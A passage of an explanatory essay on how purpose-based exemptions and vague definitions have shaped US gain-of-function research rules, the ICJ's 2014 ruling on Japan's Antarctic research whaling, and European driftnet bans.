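1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or nearly two in three. Every single approval would have been reasonable.

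### The growth limit in EcoHealth Alliance's grant

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from wildlife to people. In May 2014, five months before the pause, it won an NIH grant to study the risk from bat coronaviruses, and it passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The work included making hybrids of bat viruses related to SARS, to learn which natural viruses could infect people.

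The NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), then led by Anthony Fauci, paid for this research. In 2016 NIAID told EcoHealth that the research might fall under the pause. EcoHealth answered that it was "highly unlikely that this work would have any pathogenic potential", according to a later government audit quoted by The Daily Wire. EcoHealth also offered to stop if any hybrid grew much better than expected.

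NIAID accepted this in July 2016. Its reasons were that similar hybrids in published work had turned out less harmful, and that the new ones would use parts of viruses only distantly related to SARS. It concluded that nobody could reasonably anticipate a more dangerous virus, so the pause did not apply. As a precaution it wrote a limit into the grant. If a hybrid's growth exceeded that of the virus it was built from by more than one "log", EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and tell NIAID at once. One log is a factor of ten:

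log₁₀(growth of hybrid ÷ growth of original) > 1

If the original virus reached a million copies in a sample, for example, the hybrid would have to pass ten million.

This arrangement was sensible, and in one respect better than the pause. NIAID let the work begin based on a forecast, but a measurement could stop it if the forecast was wrong. This safeguard depended on somebody reporting the measurement, and EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant, due in 2019, did not reach the NIH until 2021. The report described an experiment in which mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH told Congress in October 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately.

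The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, faulted both the NIH and EcoHealth. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that the NIH had not followed up on the missing report for nearly two years and had given EcoHealth little guidance on how to comply with the growth limit.

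EcoHealth disputed the finding that the report was late and said it had started the submission in July 2019. The auditors found no evidence that it had finished uploading the report then. EcoHealth also denied that the experiment showed enhanced growth. It argued that its figures were counts of viral genetic material, not infectious virus, and that the early difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The auditors did not try to settle the scientific question. Even with a numerical limit of "one log", the two sides could disagree about what to count and on which day.

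HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and in January 2025 barred it from receiving federal money for five years. The NIH has said the bat viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID virus to have caused the pandemic.

### What Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci each meant

In May 2021, before the late report arrived, Fauci told a Senate hearing that the NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. In July, Republican Senator Rand Paul suggested that Fauci had lied to Congress, citing a paper from the institute that acknowledged NIH money. Paul asked how taking an animal virus and making it better at infecting people was not gain-of-function. Fauci replied that qualified staff had examined the work and judged that it was not, and that Paul did not know what he was talking about.

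Both men could have quoted the 2014 announcement. It opens by describing gain-of-function studies as "research that improves the ability of a pathogen to cause disease". That is close to what Paul meant, and it is how most people watching the hearing would have understood the term. A hybrid seems to fit this description if it makes mice sicker than the original did.

Two paragraphs later, the same announcement describes the much smaller group of projects that lost their funding. Fauci was using the regulatory meaning, which depends on what experts could have anticipated when they approved the work, even if the results later surprised them.

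In May 2024, a House committee asked Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's principal deputy director, whether the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. He said that the answer depended on the definition of gain-of-function, and that in the generic sense the NIH had funded it. He added that many laboratories do this kind of work, and that nobody regulates it because it poses no threat.

Fauci's answer was defensible as a statement about the rule, but only if NIAID's 2016 forecast was sound, and NIAID had made that forecast about a project it was already funding. His answer was misleading to the public because he gave a flat denial without first saying that he was using the narrower definition. Paul's definition is closer to ordinary speech but would make a poor rule, since it would cover a great deal of routine microbiology. The dispute has continued since Fauci's career ended. AP's *Fauci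 repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports that he declined to answer dozens of questions at another Senate hearing in July 2026, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

### Few reviews under the 2017 framework

In December 2017 HHS replaced the pause with a review procedure, the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. The framework kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated" but dropped the list of three viruses. A project now needed a special review if it was reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that someone had enhanced and that was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death.

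These conditions excluded many experiments. When the NIH explained in 2021 why EcoHealth's work had not needed this review either, it said the bat viruses had not been shown to infect people. The less scientists knew about a virus, the harder it was to argue that a modified form of it would probably cause a pandemic. The requirement of high virulence was also harder to defend after 2020, because COVID killed millions despite killing only a small share of the people it infected. In 2022 the government's biosecurity advisers proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with high fatality rates (Zimmer and Mueller 2022, New York Times).

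The framework explicitly exempted surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and the development and production of vaccines. Vaccine manufacturers need strains that grow well, and without the exemption they might have had to seek a special review for routine work. Both exemptions depended on the work's purpose, but a virus modified for a vaccine project could be as dangerous as the same virus made for another reason. In 2023 the advisers recommended ending the blanket exemptions.

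By early 2023, HHS had reviewed three projects in five years. The low number doesn't prove that anyone evaded the framework, since very few scientists do this kind of work and some may have dropped their plans. But HHS saw only the projects that the funding agency referred to it. At NIAID, grant staff screened projects first, and an internal committee then decided which to refer. The inspector general recommended that the NIH check whether NIAID's staff were following their own policy of erring "on the side of inclusion". In January 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that HHS write a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, more than eight years after the phrase came into use.

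### From review to prohibition

In May 2024, a new White House policy defined an outcome as reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident of it, but outcomes that were possible but highly unlikely did not count. The policy also lowered the severity threshold from highly virulent pathogens to those likely to cause moderate or severe disease. It sent more studies to special review than before but was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a reprint from the journal Science.

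On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for its replacement and, in the meantime, suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined this as research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", wording that the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) reproduces from an NIH notice. The research also had to be able to cause significant consequences for society and "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more resistant to treatment.

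The seven outcomes came almost unchanged from a 2012 policy on research that could be misused as a weapon. That policy used them to decide which research on 15 especially dangerous agents to review. The 2025 order used them to stop funding, and applied them to every infectious agent.

The words "seek or achieve" also arguably left out experiments in which scientists expected a virus to become more transmissible but did not want it to, until it did. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was issued in July 2026 and closed this gap. It bans federal money for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society.

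| Rule | How the result must be linked to the work | Pathogens covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | "Reasonably anticipated" | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | No new federal money |
| 2017 framework | "Reasonably anticipated" | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely and be highly virulent in people | Special review |
| 2024 policy | "Reasonably anticipated", defined as a non-trivial likelihood | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely and cause at least moderate disease | Special review |
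| 2025 order | "Seek or achieve" | Any infectious agent or toxin | Funding suspended |
| 2026 policy | "Seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" | Any biological agent | Federal money banned |

The new policy's definition of a biological agent covers microorganisms that cause disease and also any that can spoil food or damage equipment, such as bread mould. Because the definition is so broad, almost the only limit on the policy's scope is whether the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy gives examples of these consequences, including a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity, but it gives no figures.

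Work that only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, with similar harm to society, may still get federal money after a single independent body has reviewed it. For this category the drafters reused the 2024 standard of a non-trivial likelihood, but they did not define "substantial risk". If the relevant experts put the chance of a more transmissible virus at 10%, the risk is surely non-trivial. If it also counts as substantial, the work is banned; otherwise it is reviewed. An applicant near the line has a strong reason to make the experiment safer, as the drafters intended, but also to write an optimistic forecast of its risk.

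Several provisions are meant to keep researchers honest in those forecasts. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a project falls into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose its federal money for up to five years. This is a much firmer version of the condition in EcoHealth's grant, but it still penalises people for missing something they may not have been looking for.

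The policy does not prohibit the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures, but it has no blanket exemption like the one from 2017. Reviewers are supposed to weigh the possible medical benefit against the possible harm. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new agents, unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. The policy applies once someone plans to make such an agent in a laboratory.

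### Research without federal money

All these rules work through grants. In October 2022 scientists at Boston University described a hybrid of the original COVID virus and the milder Omicron variant. The NIH complained that the university should have consulted it first. The university answered that it had not needed to, because NIH grants had not paid for the experiment itself, although they had helped pay for some of the tools used in it. The 2017 framework applied to research that HHS was considering for funding, so by the university's account it did not cover the experiment.

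The case also exposed a problem with the word "enhanced". The hybrid killed 80% of the mice in the study, compared with 100% for the original virus and none for Omicron. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) stresses that the hybrid was less lethal than the original. Critics compared it with Omicron, the variant then circulating, and saw an increase from zero to 80%. A rule against making a virus more dangerous has to specify which virus is the baseline.

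The 2024 policy had the same limit. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises a New York Times opinion article that praised the policy but called for Congress to apply it to everyone who does such research, whoever pays. The 2026 policy covers some privately funded work by attaching conditions to federal grants. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences projects against the definitions and report risky ones each year, even if private donors pay for them. A company that takes no federal money is "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, and is warned that refusing could count against it if it ever applies for federal funding. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

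### The cost of broad wording, and where the policy stands

Scientists complained about the 2025 order within a day. Some researchers welcomed tighter rules, but experts told Science that the wording was vague and broad enough that it could stop useful, low-risk studies, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. Forty projects were then suspended as possibly dangerous, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to a report carried by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is usually curable, so a laboratory strain is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The 2014 pause could not have covered this work because it named only three groups of viruses. The 2025 suspensions also included some antibody research that had no direct connection with altering a pathogen.

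Other critics thought the government was doing too little. The order had set a deadline of early September 2025 for the replacement policy. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a policy and that there were signs the NIH was still funding risky virology. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, called the delay "very disappointing". Both complaints can be true, because under a vague definition nervous administrators can stop a tuberculosis laboratory's work while less nervous ones let a risky virology project continue.

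The final text remained disputed. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented it as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter control of such experiments for more than a decade, could not tell how strict the policy would be. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports him saying that the possible ways of applying it ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is more telling than the society's because he supports regulation.

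The policy's strictness will depend on guidance that each funding agency has to write. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish the guidance. Until both exist, the 2025 suspension stays in force, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that every project flagged under the order remains paused. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list for the school's researchers, still described the flagged work as paused and advised them to watch for agency guidance. By then, researchers on the tuberculosis projects had been waiting more than a year for a decision on whether the definition covered their work.

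Meanwhile, the NIH has begun to restrict work that was exempt under the earlier rules. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October the agency revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers consider at odds with the network's mission. The 2017 framework had treated collecting and sequencing such viruses as exempt surveillance.

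## When killing whales counts as research

An exemption by purpose allows an otherwise forbidden act if it is done for an approved reason. The American rules on risky virus research exempted vaccine development, and a pause on AI might exempt safety research. The moratorium on commercial whaling exempts scientific research. A scientist who harpoons a minke whale to study its stomach contents kills it just as a commercial whaler would, and may also sell the meat. Whether the hunt is legal depends on whether its scientific purpose is genuine, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, had to find a way to judge that.

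### A catch limit of zero, with an exemption

The whaling convention of 1946 keeps its detailed rules in an annex called the Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by a three-quarters majority. In 1982 the Seychelles proposed a moratorium, and the members adopted it by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions, according to the conservation group WWF. The text, in the commission's *Amendments to the Schedule*, sets catch limits of zero "for the killing for commercial purposes of whales from all stocks", starting with the 1985/86 season, but does not use the word "moratorium".

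Governments had different reasons for voting yes. Some objected to all whaling. Others worried that scientists could not supply the information the commission's method for setting catch limits required, as the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains. The amendment therefore promised a review by 1990 and allowed for higher limits once the science had improved, which gave whaling countries a respectable reason to collect data.

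Article VIII, which covers research permits, was already 36 years old when the International Whaling Commission adopted the moratorium. It requires that the whales be killed "for purposes of scientific research", but each government may allow whatever number it "thinks fit". The rest of the convention does not apply to those whales. Permit holders must also process the carcasses as far as practicable, and the government can direct what happens to the proceeds. The drafters probably wanted to prevent waste, since an adult Antarctic minke whale weighs eight to ten tons. Once the moratorium began, the clause made research a legal source of whale meat.

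Since 1979, governments have had to submit planned permits to the commission's Scientific Committee for comment. The committee cannot refuse a permit, and when its members disagree, it usually does not adopt the majority's view.

Japan made little use of Article VIII while it could hunt commercially. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* puts Japan's catch under research permits at 840 whales in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. In the 2007/08 season alone, Japan took 912.

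### Japan's Antarctic programmes

The moratorium became binding on Japan after the 1986/87 season, and Japan started its first Antarctic research programme, JARPA, the following season. The International Court of Justice recounts the programme's history in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). JARPA's stated aim was to estimate the size of the minke population and gather other data for the promised review of the moratorium. Japan first proposed to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year, then dropped the sperm whales and reduced the minke figure to 300. It later raised this to 400, plus or minus 10%. Over 18 years the programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales.

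A second programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. It had four aims: to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, to model how whale species compete for food, to track the boundaries between whale stocks, and to improve the method for setting minke catch limits. The second aim drew on a theory that earlier whaling had left fewer large whales to eat krill, a small crustacean, and so more krill for the minkes. As the large whales recovered, the minkes might decline. To study this, Japan doubled the planned minke catch and added two larger species.

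| Species | Planned catch per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005/06, then below the target every season; 103 in 2012/13 |
| Fin | 50, after two trial years at 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial years at zero | None |

The permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that the Japanese government subsidised and supervised. Sales of the meat helped pay for the work. In October 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that people prized minke meat as sashimi, and that the Antarctic programme "was necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

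By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan cited only two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two. Neither paper concerned the programme's stated aims. Japan also cited three conference presentations and eight papers for the Scientific Committee, six of which were reports on the voyages.

### Japan's case

Australia sued in 2010, and New Zealand joined the proceedings to support its interpretation of the convention. Australia called the research a "guise" for commercial whaling and quoted a Japanese official who had said in 1983 that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such statements out of context. It argued that the commission had adopted the moratorium because it lacked data, so collecting data was the obvious response.

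Japan based much of its legal argument on the plain words of the convention. Article VIII expressly allows killing whales for research and provides for the use of the carcasses. The convention also aims to make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry", so Japan saw nothing improper in research that might help commercial whaling resume at a sustainable level.

Japan also had scientific arguments. Researchers cannot examine a living whale's stomach contents or the ear plugs used to estimate its age. The ships followed routes planned in advance, including through waters with few whales, and took at most two whales, chosen at random, from any school. A commercial fleet would have gone where whales were most plentiful and picked the biggest. Australia did not argue that the planned catch would harm the stocks. Japan added that in 2010 the Scientific Committee had accepted an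 estimate of the minke whales' natural death rate based on JARPA data.

Japan blamed its small catches on a fire on its factory ship and sabotage by the protest group Sea Shepherd. It had spared the humpbacks because the commission's chair asked it to.

### Why the court neither defined science nor judged motives

Japan at first argued that judges could intervene only if a government's decision to issue a permit was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. The court disagreed, holding that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that whether a hunt is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Near the end of the hearings, Japan had accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable, though the two sides still disagreed about how closely the court should review it.

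The judges then split the treaty's phrase into two tests, and a hunt had to pass both. The first was whether the programme involved scientific research, and the second was whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research.

Australia wanted a demanding definition of research, and its expert, Marc Mangel, proposed four criteria: a definite question that mattered for conservation, appropriate methods that used killing only as a last resort, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The court did not adopt them as the definition because it thought they described well-conceived research, whereas the convention's term is only "scientific research". It also held that the commission's resolutions in favour of non-lethal methods were not a binding interpretation, since many had passed without Japan's support.

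The court did not define scientific research. JARPA II passed the first part of the court's test because it employed scientists who collected and analysed data systematically. That standard was easy to meet, but a stricter one would have required judges to assess the quality of the science, and a list of criteria would have shown the next applicant what to write in a research plan.

The court also declined to search for the government's real motive. It observed that states often pursue several goals with one policy, and that the intentions of individual officials do not settle what a programme is for. However, the research aims alone must be enough to explain the programme's size, so those other goals cannot justify killing more whales.

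Suppose a study needs 100 whales, but the government plans to kill 400 because the extra meat will pay for the ship. Under the court's rule, the programme fails because there is no scientific reason to kill the other 300. A court can establish this from the research plan and the catch records, without having to determine officials' motives. It does not matter that officials like whale meat or that they sell it.

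So the second part of the test became whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for Japan's stated aims. The judges looked at the use of lethal methods, the number of whales, how researchers had chosen that number, the gap between planned and actual catches, the timetable, the published results and the cooperation with other scientists. They did not ask whether the design was the best possible. The same test could work for other rules that grant exemptions by purpose, provided that applicants have to state their aims in advance.

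### Where the figure of 850 came from

The number of whales a study needs depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect and how soon they want to detect it. One of the things JARPA II measured was the proportion of mature female minkes that were pregnant. Japan's scientists calculated how many whales they would have to examine each year, assuming that 90% were pregnant at the start:

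| Yearly fall to detect | Whales per year, six-year study | Whales per year, 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

These figures roughly follow a general rule for detecting a steady trend:

whales per year ∝ 1 ÷ (yearly change² × length of study³)

The researchers need about four times as many whales to detect a change half as large. To get the answer in half the time, they need about eight times as many, because they have fewer years of data and the total change is smaller.

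For this measurement, Japan's scientists chose a six-year study that could detect a change of 1% to 1.5%, which required 663 to 1,617 whales. A 12-year study with the same precision would have needed only 87 to 213. The scientists made similar choices for other measurements, such as blubber thickness, and then settled on 850 whales as enough for most of them.

Australia accepted the formula and the calculations but complained that Japan had first settled on about 850 whales and then chosen the inputs to fit. The court found that Japan's plan rarely explained why its scientists wanted to detect one rate of change rather than another, although their choices kept leading to about 850. The judges wrote that this "lends support" to Australia's theory, but they accepted that unexplained choices could still be scientifically sound.

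Japan's own expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, thought the minke figure was about the right size, but he called the six-year period "arbitrary" and acknowledged that the explanations of sample sizes had not always been clear. He also had the impression that the need for funding had influenced the sample sizes, which he considered acceptable. The court objected because Article VIII allows the sale of meat from whales needed for the research, but not a larger catch to raise money.

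### The facts that decided the case

Japan's plan for the larger whales weakened its case for catching more minkes. It had used a 12-year period for fin and humpback whales, which reduced the planned catch to 50 of each a year. But by its own calculations, it needed at least 131 of each a year to detect the change it wanted to measure in their age at maturity. Walløe said the fin whale proposal was "not very well conceived". Most fin whales lived north of the research area, and the factory ship could haul only the smaller ones aboard, so the sample could not be random. Japan had justified doubling the minke catch by saying it wanted to model competition between species, but that argument was weak if the study would reveal so little about fin and humpback whales.

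Japan launched JARPA II a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA, saying it wanted to avoid a gap in the data. Even if continuity mattered, Japan could have kept to JARPA's maximum of 440 minkes while it waited for the review, but it took 853 in JARPA II's first season. The court said this supported Australia's view that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a pause.

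Japan also produced no study of whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on skin samples, satellite tags and sightings. When a judge asked what analysis it had done, Japan cited a single page from 1997 on opposing views within the Scientific Committee and an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after the programme began. The 2007 paper said that whale research is costly, so methods "which could recover the cost" were more desirable.

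The gap between Japan's planned and actual catches was perhaps the most damaging fact. For years Japan caught far fewer minkes than planned, hardly any fin whales and no humpbacks, yet it did not change its targets or aims. It told the court that a smaller catch could still give useful results if the research lasted longer or accepted less precision. That was a reasonable scientific argument, but it implied that the research had never needed 850 whales a year.

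On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. The moratorium mentions only killing "for commercial purposes", but the judges decided that its zero limit applies to all whaling except whaling that qualifies under Article VIII and subsistence hunting by aboriginal communities, which has its own rules. Australia therefore did not have to prove that JARPA II was commercial. Otherwise, a hunt that failed as science could still have escaped the moratorium because nobody had proved that it was commercial.

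The court ordered Japan to revoke its JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. It declined to add a general order against unscientific permits, because the convention already forbids them.

### The four dissents

The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014) includes the objections of the four dissenting judges. Hisashi Owada, the court's Japanese member, argued that the convention leaves the design of research mainly to the government that issues the permit. He thought judges should presume good faith and should not attempt a scientific assessment they were unqualified to make. In his view, the majority had made Japan prove that its numbers were reasonable, instead of making Australia prove that they were unreasonable.

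Ronny Abraham thought the words "for purposes of" require a court to examine what a state was trying to achieve. He thought that by comparing the programme's methods with its aims instead, the majority had acted like a scientific committee and had implicitly accused Japan of bad faith based only on doubts. Abdulqawi Yusuf also thought the majority had implicitly found bad faith. He noted that the Scientific Committee had recommended using JARPA II data in its own work on minke populations.

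Mohamed Bennouna objected to the last step, from "not research" to "covered by the moratorium". The moratorium applies to killing for commercial purposes, and he did not consider JARPA II commercial because Japan was not running it for profit. His reading is closer to the moratorium's wording, but it would have created a third category of whaling that no rule covered, and any government willing to lose money could have used it.

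The complaint about the burden of proof is also serious, since the majority's case rested largely on what Japan had failed to explain. But only Japan knew why its scientists had chosen 850. If Australia had needed to prove the reason, a government could have protected any programme by keeping poor records. Judge Kenneth Keith, who voted with the majority, described a fairly forgiving standard. The decision had to be justifiable by coherent scientific reasoning, but the court did not have to agree with it.

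### A smaller programme, then withdrawal

UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reported on the day of the judgment that Japan had said it would comply. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. But the ruling was narrow. It did not affect Japan's separate hunt in the North Pacific, and it left Japan free to whale in future within the convention's rules (Payne, *Australia v. Japan*, 2014).

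In late 2015 Japan began a redesigned Antarctic programme. It planned to catch 333 minkes a year for 12 years, dropped fin and humpback whales, and explained the numbers in much more detail. An expert panel of the commission had said the proposal did not demonstrate the need to kill whales, but Japan went ahead and took 333 in each of the next four seasons. The planned catch was much lower than before, but the actual catch was three times that of 2012/13.

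Nobody tested the new programme in court. In October 2015, two months before the fleet sailed, Japan stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea. The following year the commission declared that countries would need its approval for research hunts. It had no power to enforce this, according to The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits*, so the hunt continued.

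Japan had also asked openly for an exception. Year after year it asked the commission to let its coastal communities take 50 minke whales, and the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1999* (1999) records one of the refusals. In 2018 it proposed a broader return to commercial whaling. *IWC67 in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018), an account by the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, reports that the package would have let a simple majority set catch quotas. Members rejected it by 41 votes to 27, and Japan announced its withdrawal three months later.

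Since July 2019 Japan has hunted whales commercially in its own waters and has stayed out of the Antarctic. The research fleet's factory ship, the *Nisshin Maru*, joined the commercial hunt immediately and served until 2023. Its replacement, the *Kangei Maru*, visited the port of Hakata in August 2026. Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026) reports that the owner said it hoped the visit would encourage more local people to eat whale meat.

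### Norway and Iceland opted out

Norway and Iceland now whale commercially without claiming that it is research. Under the convention, a member that objects to a rule change within 90 days is not bound by it, and Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982. Because Norway openly refused the rule, its whaling does not rely on a disputed definition that a court could test, as one did with JARPA II.

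Iceland did not object, so the moratorium bound it. The country left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium, and resumed commercial hunting in 2006. Several members disputed the reservation because it gave Iceland the exemption it had failed to claim by objecting in time.

Both countries used research permits before they relied on these opt-outs. Iceland killed an average of 90 whales a year under such permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by campaign groups. Norway also issued research permits before it resumed commercial whaling in 1993, with a catch of 157 minkes, the Environmental Investigation Agency says. WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations* (2010) lists 69 minkes taken by South Korea under research permits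 in 1986/87. For a government under pressure to stop whaling, a research permit was the quickest way to continue some of it while looking for a more permanent option.

### Catches before and after

The yearly catch fell by more than 80% before the moratorium began:

| Period | Whales killed per year |
|---|---|
| 1960s | about 70,000 |
| Early 1980s | more than 10,000 |
| 1986 | 6,718 |
| 2023 | 1,213 |

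The figures for 1986 and 2023 come from Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. The long-run data that Our World in Data (2026) uses leave out aboriginal hunting before 1990 and include it afterwards, which makes the fall look slightly smaller than it was. Much of the early decline happened because whalers had run short of whales and because the commission had already banned the hunting of some species, including humpbacks in 1963, rather than because of the moratorium.

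The moratorium had little effect on the two largest fleets in its first season. Japan and the Soviet Union, which had both objected, took 4,969 minkes in the Antarctic in 1985/86, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. That was more than five times the largest annual minke catch planned under JARPA II. Catches dropped sharply only when the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987 and Japan gave up its objection and switched to permits for a few hundred whales. Measured only by the number of whales caught, the research exemption was a much smaller loophole than the objections had been.

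Research whaling kept a fleet, its crews and a market for the meat in existence for three decades. Japan, Norway and Iceland together killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, by the Environmental Investigation Agency's count, or somewhat over 1,100 a year. None of the 1,213 whales killed worldwide in 2023 were taken under a research permit. Aboriginal hunters took 369, and countries outside the commission, almost entirely Japan, took 294. The other 550 were killed under Norway's objection or Iceland's reservation, or in breach of the rules.

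## Which nets, boats and fish a fishing ban covers

Fishing bans often apply to a type of equipment, which an inspector can check on the spot, or only to the fish a crew set out to catch. Crews then have a reason to modify the equipment, or to bring in the same fish while officially fishing for something else.

### How long a driftnet has to be

A driftnet hangs in the water like a curtain, with floats along the top and weights along the bottom, and moves with the sea instead of being fixed to the seabed. European crews have used small ones since Roman times. After the Second World War, nylon made much longer nets cheap. By the 1980s Japanese and Taiwanese fleets were using them far from home to catch tuna and squid, but the nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and young fish.

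In December 1989 the UN General Assembly recommended moratoria on "large-scale" driftnet fishing by mid-1992. Its resolution, *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989), noted that the nets could be 48 kilometres long or more and that over a thousand vessels used them. The resolution excluded small-scale coastal fishing but gave no length at which a net became large-scale. A firmer resolution, *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources* (1991), called for a global moratorium on the high seas by the end of 1992 and didn't define the term either.

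Governments took the missing length limit from a regional treaty of November 1989, in which South Pacific states agreed to ban driftnets longer than 2.5 kilometres. The legal scholar Richard Caddell writes in *The prohibition of driftnet fishing in European Community waters* that they apparently chose that figure because it was the usual length of their own fleets' nets and was close to an existing American limit. Neither reason concerns how many dolphins a net of that length kills, but the limit was practical because it stopped the foreign fleets without affecting local boats. The treaty also covered "a combination of nets", so a crew could not get around the limit by setting ten nets of 2.4 kilometres.

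UN resolutions of this kind are not normally binding, but most coastal states adopted the 2.5-kilometre limit, and Caddell found generally good compliance outside European waters. The moratorium did not apply in coastal waters or anywhere in the Baltic, because the Baltic has no high seas.

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wrote the 2.5-kilometre limit into its own law in 1992, but it let French boats fishing for albacore tuna in the Atlantic use nets of up to 5 kilometres until the end of 1993. That fleet had started as an experiment with two boats in the 1980s, and by 1994 more than 60 boats had licences.

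In 1998 the Community went much further than the UN had. From 2002 it banned driftnets of any length for catching listed species, including tuna, swordfish and sharks. A boat could still carry up to 2.5 kilometres of driftnet for unlisted fish. An inspector who found a short net on deck therefore had to work out which fish the crew was after.

### France's stabilised net

None of these European rules defined a driftnet. French crews in the Mediterranean were catching bluefin tuna and swordfish with a *thonaille*, a net steadied by a floating anchor. Agence Europe's *European Court of Justice delivers judgment on "thonaille"* (2009) put the fleet at about 80 boats, all under 18 metres long. France argued that a stabilised net was not a driftnet, and in 2003 it created a special permit for the thonaille. France's highest administrative court annulled the permit rules in 2005 after environmental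 groups sued. According to Caddell's *Caught in the Net* (2010), the authorities seem to have issued permits for 2006 and 2007 anyway.

The Community finally adopted a definition in June 2007. *Council Regulation (EC) No 809/2007* (2007) defines a driftnet as any gillnet that floats at or below the surface, "drifting with the current, either independently or with the boat". It adds that the net may have "devices aiming to stabilise the net or to limit its drift", wording clearly written to cover the thonaille. According to the preamble, the definition did not extend the existing restrictions, which implied that the French boats had been breaking the law since 2002.

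The European Commission, which enforces Community law, took France to the Community's Court of Justice, and France asked the same court to annul the definition. The court ruled against France in both cases on 5 March 2009.

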